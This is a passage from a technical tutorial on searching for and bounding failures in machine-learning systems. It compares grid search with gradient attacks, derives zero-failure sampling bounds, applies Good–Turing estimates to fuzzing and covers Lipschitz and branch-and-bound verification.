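5. Do this for several images and compare the images for which each method found a failure.

Failures that only the grid finds are a sign of *obfuscated gradients*, a term from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) for gradients that a defence has made useless to an attacker. Grid search needs a system that gives the same output each time it receives the same input, so Lucas and colleagues recommend fixing the random numbers in a randomised defence before testing it.

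They tried it on a defence whose weakness other researchers had already exposed. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) changed what each layer of a network passes on to the next. An ordinary layer passes on all its positive outputs, but a k-Winners-Take-All layer passes on only the k largest and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image can alter which outputs are largest, which can rearrange everything in the later layers. Xiao and colleagues intended this disruption to defeat gradient attacks.

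The resulting score is made up of tiny plateaus. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) plots the score and shows it staying roughly constant and then jumping, several times within a 0.1% change to the image. The gradient at any point describes only the current plateau and contains no information about the next one. To get round this, the paper's attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each of 100 steps. Robust accuracy fell from the claimed 13.1% to 0% for an ordinary network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one. The defence is a good test for Subspace Grid-sweep because these failures had been there all along.

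### What the sweep found

Each row below covers slices of one size in the defended network. The percentages are out of the images for which at least one method found a failure.

| Dimensions | Grid values per axis | Grid | Random points | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 97% | 94% | 60% | 96% |
| 2 | 51 | 91% | 89% | 66% | 96% |
| 3 | 21 | 93% | 90% | 63% | 91% |
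| 4 | 11 | 93% | 90% | 65% | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 96% | 86% | 63% | 88% |
| 6 | 9 | 100% | 81% | 64% | 83% |

Lucas and colleagues ran the same comparison on an undefended network, where PGD with 10 or 20 starts found every image that any method found, for slices of every size. The gap in the defended network is therefore good evidence that something about the defence hinders gradients. This gap is clearest for a single start and for the larger slices. With 20 starts, PGD on the defended network did almost as well as the grid in one dimension and better in two.

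Each percentage is a share of the images that at least one method caught, so the grid's 100% in six dimensions doesn't mean that it found every vulnerable image. If 30 images were vulnerable and the methods together caught 20, a grid that caught the same 20 would score 100% while missing ten. The denominator can also change from row to row, so PGD's fall from 96% to 83% doesn't show that it found fewer failures in larger slices.

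Lucas and colleagues conclude from these shares that k-Winners-Take-All makes failures harder to find without making them less common. The shares can't support all of that, because the percentages for the two networks have different denominators and so can't show whether failures are equally common in both. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues is much better evidence that k-Winners-Take-All doesn't make failures less common.

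In six dimensions, a grid with nine values per axis is coarse enough that it will quite likely miss some failures. The points are at least 0.11 apart along each axis in a slice 1.0 wide, so the grid is certain to hit a ball-shaped failure region only if the region's diameter is more than a quarter of that width. Nine values on six axes make 531,441 combinations, but most of these fall outside the allowed distance, because a six-dimensional ball fills only 8% of the cube around it. Lucas and colleagues warn that the grid can miss regions near the surface of the ball, where the outer tenth of the radius contains 47% of the volume.

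They added the random points partly to make up for this, but in six dimensions the share of vulnerable images that the random points found was 19 percentage points lower than the grid's. They don't explain why, and because they report only percentages, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

### Six dimensions out of 3,072

A six-dimensional slice has 0.2% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) ran PGD in random slices of different sizes. Its success fell markedly only when the slice had less than about 10% of the dimensions, which would be about 307 for CIFAR-10.

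For a slice with k of the D dimensions and an allowed distance ε, they found that the success rate depends almost entirely on one number:

ε × (k / D)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here p describes how the tester measures distance. For the straight-line distance that Lucas and colleagues used, p and q are both 2. A random six-dimensional slice with ε = 0.5 then gives

0.5 × √(6 / 3,072) ≈ 0.022.

PGD in that slice should succeed about as often as PGD in the whole image with a limit of 0.022 instead of 0.5.

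A linear model explains the formula. Suppose the classifier's score is linear near the image and falls fastest along some direction w. An attacker who can change the whole image moves along w, but one confined to a slice can use only the part of w that lies in it. In a random k-dimensional slice of a D-dimensional space, that part is about √(k / D) times as long as w. The confined attacker must therefore move about √(D / k) times as far to lower the score by the same amount, which is about 23 times as far for six dimensions out of 3,072.

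If a grid search over a few random slices of the space around an image finds no adversarial inputs, that is hardly any evidence that there are none nearby. The grid is useful for checking the gradients, but it can't replace a search of the whole space.

Godfrey and colleagues point out that their results are averages over random slices and that specially chosen slices can be much worse for the classifier. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a way to choose them. The method is to find as many mutually perpendicular directions as possible that each raise the loss by at least γ within the allowed distance. If a step along the gradient raises the loss by G, there can be at most (G / γ)² such directions, because their squared gains can't add up to more than G². For G = 10 and γ = 2.5, the maximum is 16. A grid over a few of these directions would be far more likely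 to find failures than a random slice. But the method takes its directions from the gradient, so against k-Winners-Take-All it would need the averaged gradient of Tramèr and colleagues.

### When a grid beats gradients, and when it doesn't

The standard classifiers that Engstrom and colleagues tested had no defence designed to spoil their gradients, and the grid still won easily. The images could shift by about 10% of their size in each direction and rotate by up to 30° either way. These are the accuracies that remained after each kind of search (ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs):

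| Images | Unchanged | One random change | 200 gradient steps | Worst of 10 random changes | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps from a random start did about as well as a single random change. Engstrom and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss, which has many low peaks where the search gets stuck and, for MNIST, large flat stretches. The angles that fool a classifier are also scattered among angles it classifies correctly.

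That is probably most of the explanation, but the comparison put the gradient search at a disadvantage. Each of its runs had only one starting point, and the starting point matters a lot in such a bumpy landscape. Twenty starts of ten steps each would have used the same total number of steps and might well have done better than the ten random draws.

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that a grid finds the most failures under shifts and rotations. Refining the grid from 775 points to 7,500 lowered accuracy only slightly, so the coarser grid had already found failures for most of the images where the finer one did. In the same experiments, five gradient steps seemed more efficient for finding difficult training examples than picking the worst of several random changes.

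*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite result for five parameters: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. Its attack adjusts one parameter at a time by following that parameter's gradient for ten steps, and it restarts from five different points. The attack fooled the classifiers more often than a grid search did and took far less computation.

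As parameters are added, a grid search grows much faster than a gradient attack. With five parameters, ten steps for each and five restarts, the attack takes 5 × 10 × 5 = 250 gradient steps. A grid with K values per parameter needs K^5 evaluations, which is 243 for three values, 3,125 for five and 100,000 for ten. Using 31 values for every parameter, as Engstrom and colleagues did for the angle, would take 28.6 million. A fine enough grid would match the attack's success rate, and Hsiung and colleagues say that a grid would need more points to succeed more often, but they had to compare their attack with a grid small enough to run.

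The loss landscape wasn't smooth in their experiments either, and they describe it as highly complex. Their attack succeeded slightly less often if it kept going after finding a failure, presumably because it sometimes moved back out of the failure region. Restarts probably helped, and so did adjusting the parameters one at a time, since the attack generally did worse when they adjusted all five together.

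The two results are fairly consistent. With three parameters and quick evaluations, a grid can be dense enough that the shape of the margins doesn't matter. By five or six parameters, a feasible grid has such wide gaps that even an unreliable gradient is usually worth following if the search restarts often. Between these cases, a tester can run a coarse grid first, then start the guided search from its lowest margins and from some of its untested gaps.

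### Coordinates that hide failures

A tester can cover a space evenly in one set of coordinates and very unevenly in another. The choice of coordinates matters a lot in Jiang and colleagues' main experiment, where a simulated surgical robot has to pull a needle out of an eye in a straight line through a small entry port. A run fails if the tip touches the surrounding tissue.

The experiment compared three ways of choosing the three numbers that describe the starting position. The first used the x, y and z coordinates of the tip. The second, called task coordinates, used two angles for the direction of the needle and one depth along it. The third used principal component analysis, a statistical method that replaced the five motor settings with three combinations of them. The experiment ran 18,412 random tests for each choice and measured coverage on the same 5,075 cells throughout. Failures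 were sorted into seven patterns by the path that the tip took before the first violation.

| Coordinates | Coverage (average per run) | Failures | Failure patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 51.0% | 943 | 1 |
| Angles and depth | 52.2% | 624 | 6 |
| Principal components | 50.0% | 409 | 1 |

In all 943 failures in the x, y, z tests, the tip went from inside the eye straight into the tissue. A tester who looked only at coverage and the number of failures would have picked these coordinates as the best of the three. In the tests with angles and depth, 609 of the 624 failures followed the same pattern, and the other 15 followed five different ones. Some of those 15 happened after the needle had safely entered the port or left the eye.

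Luck is a poor explanation for the difference, even though fifteen is a small number. If the x, y, z tests had produced the rarer patterns at the same rate, the chance of seeing none in 18,412 tests would have been about 3 in 10 million.

A more likely explanation is that the coordinates change which positions random tests tend to sample. The tip's position is the entry port plus the depth times the direction, so a small range of angles covers much less space near the port than further in. A range of 5° is 0.17 mm wide at a depth of 2 mm and 1.7 mm wide at 20 mm. Drawing x, y and z uniformly therefore puts only about an eighth of the tests in the nearer half of the depths, whereas drawing the depth uniformly puts half of them there. An x, y, z grid with a spacing of 1 mm could miss a failure region 5° wide near the port. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison combines the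 effect of the coordinates with that of the sampling, and they don't establish which positions caused the rare patterns.

Another problem with x, y and z is that most combinations are impossible. Only 4.79% of the random x, y, z candidates were positions the robot could take without breaking its constraints, compared with 24.51% for the principal components and 100% for angles and depth. A plain grid over the x, y, z box would also waste most of its points on impossible positions, although a program can filter these out before running the simulation.

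Even in the best coordinates, a grid with one test in each of the 5,075 cells found only three of the seven failure patterns. Jiang and colleagues conclude that different settings in the same cell can fail in different ways. That is surely true, but the grid also had about a quarter as many tests as the random search. At the random search's rates, that many tests would produce on average only 1.4 cases of one missing pattern and 1.1 of another, so the grid could easily have missed both by chance. A genetic search in the same coordinates found all seven patterns while covering 11.7% of the cells, though it began with information from earlier tests about where the risk was.

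A tester can check for this problem by converting the logged settings into a second set of physically meaningful coordinates and redrawing the map of cells, which doesn't require a new simulator. If large gaps appear, the next random sample should be uniform in the new coordinates.

### Choosing which fixed parameter to free next

Sometimes the missing failures depend on something that the tests never vary. Freeing everything at once is usually too expensive for a grid, so the tester needs an order:

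1. List everything that the tests hold fixed, with its current value and the values that it takes in use. Include choices that aren't numbers. Hsiung and colleagues found that even the order of the image changes matters. A standard CIFAR-10 classifier kept 59.7% accuracy when the order was random and 44.2% when the attack could choose it.
2. Take about 20 settings of the free parameters, half of them random and half with the lowest margins so far. At each one, sweep every fixed item through about five values on its own and note the largest drop in the margin.
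3. Run a few hundred tests in which all the fixed items vary at random together. If margins fall much lower than they did in the single sweeps, some of the items probably act in combination, like the shifts and rotations of the MNIST digits. Sweep pairs of them to find out which.
4. Free the item or pair with the largest drop. If nothing stands out, free the one whose fixed value is least typical of real use.
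5. Search again, and plant new failures that also depend on the freed item. The old detection probability doesn't carry over to a larger space.
6. Report any null result together with the values that are still fixed.

In the invented example with three extra parameters, step 2 takes 20 × 3 × 5 = 300 evaluations. Suppose the fourth parameter lowers the margin by up to 0.4 and the other two lower it by no more than 0.03. The tester then adds the fourth to the grid, which grows from 2,601 points to 44,217. If that is too many, the tester can use a spacing of 0.1, which needs only 5 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 5,000 points, but the guarantee would cover only cubes with a side of at least 0.1.

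The sweeps can't detect a failure region surrounded by flat margins, so the fourth parameter might look harmless when it isn't. Some of the budget should therefore go to random draws that vary all six parameters. Suppose a failure region has a side of 0.06 in each of the first four parameters and doesn't depend on the other two. Ten thousand of these draws would find it with probability 23%. A search that keeps the fourth parameter at 0.5 has at most a 6.4% chance, even with unlimited evaluations.

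## What zero failures in a random sample establishes

A random sample that contains no failures gives a statistical upper bound on the total share of the region that fails, whatever shape the failures have. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes this as a well-established technique, typically used in mechanical and electrical engineering. Random sampling isn't guaranteed to hit any failure region, while a grid is guaranteed to hit only compact ones above a certain size.

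### The bound after n clean draws

Let p be the share of the region that fails. If a tester makes n independent draws, uniform over the region, they all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound, U, is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If more than U of the region failed, the sample would have contained at least one failure with probability above 95%.

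Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When U is small, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so

U ≈ 3 / n.

For 100 draws, the exact bound is 2.95% and the approximation is 3%. For ten draws, they are 25.9% and 30%. The approximation is always slightly too high, so it never understates the bound. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same formula for false alarms in a detector of AI-written text. To get the bound below 0.1%, a developer needs 2,995 human-written documents with no false alarms.

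The more familiar interval, the average plus or minus two standard errors, doesn't work here. With no failures, the average and the estimated standard error are both zero, so the upper limit is zero however many draws are made. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) warns that for rare events such intervals can miss the true value far more often than intended, even with very large samples.

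In the invented example, suppose that 10,000 fresh draws from the apparently safe half all pass. The bound is then 0.03%, which is wrong because the hidden cube takes up 0.0432% of the half. There is a 1.3% chance that 10,000 draws all miss the cube. The 95% means that over many tests, each with the number of draws fixed in advance, at most 5% will produce a bound below the true share. It isn't the probability that the true share in this particular region is below 0.03%, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

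### How large a failure region can still be

The half has a volume of 0.5, so failures that take up a share U of it have a volume of 0.5 × U. If they all lie in one cube, its side in d dimensions is (0.5 × U)^(1/d). For 10,000 clean draws and three parameters, that is

0.00015^(1/3) ≈ 0.053.

With the three extra parameters from the grid example, the volume stays the same but the side is much longer:

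| Clean draws | Largest failing share | Side of the largest cube, 3 parameters | Side of the largest cube, 6 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.053 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.011 | 0.11 |

If the failing inputs form a cube, halving its side means a random sample needs 8 times as many draws to have the same chance of hitting it with three parameters, and 64 times as many with six. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, a cube with 0.03% of the volume of the input space would span 99.7% of the range of each value.

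The bound applies to the combined volume of all the failures. They could form one cube of side 0.053, a thousand cubes of side 0.0053, or a thin sheet across the whole half.

### Why a small share is no comfort against an adversary

If settings arrive at random, a failing share of 0.03% means at most about 300 failures in a million uses. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each failure is. But an adversary who finds one failing setting can use it every time, so the failure rate under attack can be 100% however small the failing share is.

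Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how much easier it is to find failures when someone chooses the test settings. They trained one kind of agent to drive a simulated car without hitting a wall and another to keep a simulated humanoid standing. Each driving test began with a random track, and each humanoid test began with a random standing pose.

Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict how likely each starting condition was to cause a failure. The final agents failed too rarely to provide enough training examples, so the network learned from records of the agents earlier in training, when failures were more common. Their adversary then drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

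| Agent | Random episodes per failure found | Learned adversary's episodes per failure found |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

These are medians over five agents of each kind. If a humanoid agent fails once in 110,000 random episodes, a test of 10,000 random episodes has a 91% chance of finding no failures. The resulting upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate would be correct, since the true rate is about 0.0009%, but the adversary would need only about 33 episodes to make the agent fall.

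The adversary still searched many poses, about 330,000 at 10,000 per episode, but the predictor could rank them with very little computation. It also had the records of the agent's training, which an outside attacker might not have. A simpler adversary, which retried the poses that had caused falls during training, needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found none for one of the five humanoid agents, because that agent had learned to handle those poses while still failing on others.

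In another experiment, Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the tests couldn't show which of the 36 was the most reliable.

### When the bound does not hold

The most common mistake is to count evaluations that an optimizer chose toward the sample size n. They don't belong there because a thousand evaluations from a guided search may all lie in one corner of the region, and the choice of each depends on earlier results. They provide a different kind of evidence, which depends on the search's probability of detecting a failure. The simplest remedy is to leave them out and draw a fresh random sample.

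Alternatively, the tester can use *importance sampling*, which means sampling unevenly with known probabilities and correcting for it. Suppose the tester decides in advance to put half the draws in the layer next to the known failures, which makes up 20% of the apparently safe half. Each failure found in the layer counts as 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 of a failure, and each one found elsewhere counts as 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. If the tester finds no failures, they multiply the bound by the largest weight, because the areas with that weight received the fewest draws for their size. For 10,000 draws, this gives 1.6 × 0.03% = 0.048%.

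Uesato and colleagues used weights of this kind to estimate failure rates with their predictor. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability, compared with 510,000 for plain random sampling. They acknowledge that if the predictor rates some dangerous poses as safe, a limited sample will often underestimate the failure rate.

A random sample can also differ from the settings that come up in use. Suppose the tester drew all three parameters uniformly, but in 40% of real uses the third parameter is below 0.05. These settings make up only 5% of the sample, so they are eight times as common in use, and the failure rate in use could be as high as 8 × 0.03% = 0.24%. Drawing the sample from a record of real use is better. If that isn't possible, the tester should multiply the bound by the largest ratio of frequency in use to frequency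 in the sample. No finite ratio is large enough for an adversary, who can pick the same setting every time.

If a tester chooses a region because its samples showed no failures, then calculates the bound from those same samples, the bound can be far too low. Suppose the system fails on 5% of the settings in each of 500 cells, and the tester draws 20 settings from each cell. About 179 cells (36%) will show no failures by chance. A tester who calls those cells the safe region has 3,580 clean draws and calculates an upper bound of 0.08%, when the true failure rate there is 5%. Fixing the region's boundaries before drawing a new sample avoids this error. In this example, 100 new draws from the 179 cells would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one failure.

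The same thing happens when someone tunes the system until it passes. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* considers the case where developers have already adjusted a system's parameters to pass the test. The final test should therefore use a sample the developers haven't seen, and a repaired system needs another unseen sample.

The tester also has to fix the number of draws in advance. A tester who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 10,000 draws in a row without one, even from a region with many failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) instead uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of wider intervals that holds for every sample size at once. This lets the tester stop at any time, as long as every result counts, including failures.

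A scorer that misses failures makes the bound too low. If it detects a share s of them, the clean sample limits s × p, so the tester has to divide the bound by s. The same formula can bound the scorer's miss rate. If the scorer catches all of 50 outputs known to be wrong, its miss rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%, which raises the bound on failures from 0.03% to 0.032%. Each of the two bounds can be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined result has only 90% confidence. It also covers only failures like the 50 examples, since the scorer might miss every failure of some other kind.

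Reading a random sample of the outputs that passed doesn't require guessing what the failures look like, but it is slow. If all 300 outputs in a sample are correct, up to 1% of all the passes could still be wrong, a far weaker limit than 0.03%.

### Bounds for many regions at once

Suppose the tester divides the half into 20 equal boxes, makes 500 draws in each and finds no failures. The 95% bound for each box is 0.6%. Any one of these bounds has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, but for 20 independent bounds the chance that at least one is wrong can reach

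1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

The usual remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of regions. With m regions and n draws in each, the bound becomes

U = 1 − (0.05 / m)^(1/n) ≈ ln(20m) / n.

For 20 regions with no failures, the upper bound on each region's failure rate is about 6 / n, where n is the number of draws per region, or 1.2% with 500 draws each. All 20 bounds hold at once with at least 95% confidence, even if the 20 samples aren't independent of each other. The bound rises slowly with the number of regions, reaching 9.9 / n for 1,000. The tester must count every region tested, including those left out of the final report.

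A single claim about the whole half needs no correction, so the 10,000 draws together still limit the share of the half that fails to 0.03%. The limit also holds when each box gets the same number of draws instead of the draws being spread at random, because this can only lower the chance of missing a given set of failures.

### Separating what is sampled from what is unresolved

Sometimes a tester can determine whether part of a region contains failures without sampling it, and sometimes the tester can't test part of it at all. Ray and Thakkar handle both cases in DiSE, a tool that estimates how often ordinary software fails when its inputs follow a known distribution.

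DiSE starts with all possible inputs as one region and splits it along conditions in the program's code, such as whether x is below 50. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, tries to prove that every input in the new region gives the same result. If the proof succeeds, DiSE calculates the region's share of the inputs exactly and takes no samples there. Otherwise it samples inside the region or splits it again, whichever is expected to reduce the error more for the computation required.

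The total error has two parts. The first is the sampling uncertainty of each sampled region, multiplied by that region's share of the inputs. The second is the full share of every region that has neither a proof nor any samples, since all of it might fail. In the invented example, suppose the simulator crashes in 5 of the 500 cells. Those cells are 1% of the half, so the tester can't claim that the failing share is below 1%, however many draws from the other 495 pass.

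In one of Ray and Thakkar's examples, a safety monitor can fail only when x is at least 50, which happens for 0.57% of inputs. A single proof rules out failure on the other 99.43%. DiSE then samples only from the 0.57%, where each draw is about 175 times as useful as a draw from the whole distribution.

They compared DiSE with splitting alone and with sampling alone on 126 small programs from a software-verification competition:

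| Method | Programs with an exact answer | Median error margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 0 | 0.05% |
| Splitting only | 51 | 4.3% |
| DiSE | 59 | 0.30% |

DiSE did at least as well as splitting alone on 121 of the programs. It beat sampling on 64 programs and lost on 62, and its median margin was six times as wide as sampling's. The comparison is slightly unfair to DiSE because its intervals allow it to stop at any time, while the sampling intervals hold only for a fixed number of draws. Sampling is also hard to beat on programs that almost always give the same result, as many in this set did.

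Ray and Thakkar started with 601 programs and got the 126 by removing those that DiSE couldn't handle, including 147 on which it ran out of time. They also had to invent the input distribution, because the competition doesn't supply one. The results are therefore a fair test of the method on small integer programs, but they provide little evidence about neural networks, which are much harder for a solver to analyze.

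The method is most useful for very strict targets. A tester needs about three billion clean runs to show by sampling alone that at most one input in a billion fails. If a proof covers all but a thousandth of the inputs, three million clean runs inside that thousandth are enough, and if it covers all but a millionth, 3,000 are enough. Ray and Thakkar calculated these numbers but did not test them. They also assume that the input distribution is known exactly, and leave estimated distributions to future work.

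### Estimating behaviour that nobody has seen

The zero-failure bound uses only the number of clean draws, but another method also considers how varied their behaviour was. If new kinds of behaviour were still appearing in the last few hundred draws, the sample has probably missed many others.

During the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts, Alan Turing and I.J. Good worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher and developed a way to estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred. Ecologists use it for species they haven't yet observed. If f₁ is the number of species that occur exactly once in n draws, the *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next draw belongs to a new species is

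f₁ / n.

If any given draw in the sample had come last, it would have been new exactly when its species occurs nowhere else in the sample. This condition holds for f₁ of the n draws.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this to fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes and security holes. A species could be a path through the program's code or a particular crash. If nothing has crashed the program so far, any crash would be a new species, so the probability that the next input causes a crash can't exceed the probability that it reveals a new species.

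Suppose the tester in the invented example sorts the 10,000 clean results into kinds of behaviour, and 12 kinds occur only once. The estimated probability that the next draw shows a new kind is then 12/10,000, or 0.12%. As a limit on failures, this is weaker than the 0.03% from the zero-failure bound, and it is only an estimate, with no confidence level. It is more useful for deciding whether to keep sampling. If 400 kinds had occurred only once, about 4% of further draws would show something new, and a larger sample would be well worth taking.

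One run of a program passes through many pieces of code, which can greatly inflate the Good–Turing estimate. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented example in which the 100th run enters a rarely visited part of a program. The number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated probability rises from 0.04 to 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of Good–Turing's, although the two were almost equally inaccurate on one program, Libpng.

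Those tests used a fuzzer that drew all its inputs from the same distribution. Most modern fuzzers are adaptive. They save any input that reaches new code and make many altered copies of it, which helps them find bugs but biases the estimate in two ways. First, the altered copies often repeat the saved input's behaviour, so rare behaviour quickly stops counting as having occurred only once. Second, the fuzzer keeps getting closer to code it couldn't reach before, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the run, but the estimate still includes the early inputs, which had almost no chance of finding it.

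In his first study, Böhme ran an adaptive fuzzer on six programs and found that the estimates worked reasonably well. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, concluded that estimators made for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who relied on them might stop a run that would have to be orders of magnitude longer to reach the acceptable risk. The later finding deserves more weight because it addresses this bias directly.

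One correction for adaptive fuzzers counts only behaviour seen since the fuzzer last saved a new input, because the distribution stays the same between saves. A second makes a separate estimate for each saved input and averages the estimates, weighting each by how often the fuzzer picks that input. Lee and Böhme report that the second worked best in earlier experiments and that the first sometimes gave estimates that were too low.

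The bias may also fade late in a long run, once the fuzzer's own results no longer change its search much. One proposed sign is that the number of pieces of code reached exactly once equals the number reached exactly twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) is a plan to test that idea by comparing adaptive and purely random fuzzers, and by using artificial programs with a known amount of reachable code. Until there are results, a tester who has used a guided search should calculate the Good–Turing estimate only from a separate random sample. The 10,000 draws used for the zero-failure bound can also be used for this estimate.

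## Proving that a region contains no failures

A random sample with no failures bounds how common failures are likely to be, but only a proof can rule them out. The simplest proof combines a grid search with a bound on how fast the margin can change.

### Turning a grid into a proof

Suppose the tester knows that the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, where the distance between two settings is the largest difference in any one parameter. L is called a *Lipschitz constant*. Suppose also that every setting in the region is within a distance r of some grid point. Then the margin at any setting is at most L × r lower than at that grid point. So if the lowest margin on the grid is greater than L × r, the margin is positive throughout the region and the region contains no failures.

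In the invented example, the cells of the 2,601-point grid are up to 1/17 ≈ 0.0588 wide, so r is half of that, or 0.0294. If L = 10, the lowest margin on the grid has to exceed

10 × 0.0294 = 0.294.

Suppose the lowest margin is only 0.2. All 2,601 settings passed, but the margin could fall from 0.2 to zero over a distance of 0.02, and some settings are farther than that from any grid point. The cells therefore have to be narrower than 0.04, which takes 13 values of the first parameter and 26 of each of the others:

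13 × 26 × 26 = 8,788 points.

Every setting is then within 1/52 ≈ 0.0192 of a grid point, and 10 × 0.0192 = 0.192 is less than 0.2. This completes the proof if the margin is still at least 0.2 at every point on the new grid.

The tester can vary the spacing between points. A margin of m at one setting rules out failures at any distance below m / L from it. With L = 10, a margin above 0.5 at the centre of a cell of side 0.1 rules out failures in the whole cell, so the tester can use closely spaced points only in cells with low margins. Unlike refinement in an ordinary grid search, this method can't miss a failure surrounded by high margins, because a valid L means that the margins near any failure must be low.

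### Why an estimated L proves nothing

Estimating L from the log gives only a lower bound. The estimate is the largest value, over many pairs of tested settings, of the change in margin divided by the distance between them. The margin may change much faster somewhere that nobody tested.

Suppose the apparently safe half contains a failing cube of side 0.03, and the margin is 0.64 everywhere else in that half. The margin jumps from 0.64 to below zero at the faces of the cube, so no finite Lipschitz constant L is valid. There is a 58% chance that 10,000 uniform draws all miss the cube. If they do, every sampled margin is 0.64 and the estimate of L is zero, even after multiplying it by ten for safety. That estimate is right only if there is no cube, so relying on it assumes what the tester is trying to prove.

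The tester has to derive a valid L from the formulas inside the system. For 3a − 2b + c, L is the sum of the sizes of the coefficients, 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Many neural networks alternate between linear layers and a step called *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the tester can calculate a limit for each linear layer and multiply the limits together. The product is a valid L but often far too large to use. Three layers with a limit of 10 each give L = 1,000, and with a lowest margin of 0.2 the grid would need about 7.8 billion points.

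### Bounding the margin over a whole box

Verification tools usually calculate a separate lower bound on the margin for each box of settings. The easiest way to calculate this bound is *interval arithmetic*, which replaces every number in the calculation with a range and takes the worst case at each step.

Take a system with one parameter, x, between 0 and 1, and the margin

m(x) = x² − x + 0.3.

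For x between 0 and 1, the margin x² − x + 0.3 is lowest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.05, so there are no failures. Interval arithmetic puts both x² and x between 0 and 1, which gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7. This bound is far too low because it combines the value of x² at x = 0 with the value of x at x = 1.

*Branch and bound* improves the result by splitting the box:

1. Calculate a lower bound on the margin over the box.
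2. If the bound is positive, accept the box as free of failures.
3. Otherwise, run the system at the centre of the box. If the margin there is zero or negative, report the failure and stop.
4. If the centre passes, cut the box in half and return to step 1 with each half.

The first few boxes go like this:

| Box | Lower bound | Margin at the centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7 | 0.05 | split |
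| 0 to 0.5 | 0 − 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 | 0.1125 | split |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 − 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.05 | not needed | accept |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.0625 − 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.1375 | 0.0656 | split |

The method finishes with 15 accepted boxes, the narrowest 1/32 wide, which together prove that the margin is positive from 0 to 1. If the formula ended in 0.2 instead of 0.3, the first run at the centre would find a failure, with a margin of −0.05.

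A better bound needs far fewer boxes. The curve x² never falls below the straight line x − 0.25, which touches it at x = 0.5. Replacing x² with that line gives

m(x) ≥ (x − 0.25) − x + 0.3 = 0.05.

The x cancels out, and a single box is enough. *Linear bound propagation* does the same for a whole network, bounding each nonlinear step above and below with straight lines. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools still combine this method with branch and bound and run both on graphics processors.

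Many tools also split on neurons instead of parameters. A ReLU neuron is linear once the sign of its input is fixed, so the tool can handle the positive and negative cases separately. A network with 300 such neurons has at most 2^300 combinations of cases. That is far too many to check one by one, but a tool can use good bounds to eliminate huge numbers of them at once.

All of this requires the system's weights or code. A tester who can only submit inputs and read scores can't calculate these bounds.

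### Soundness, completeness and unanswered questions

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a box that contains a failure. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves that the box contains no failures or finds one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool PyRAT as both sound and complete for ReLU networks.

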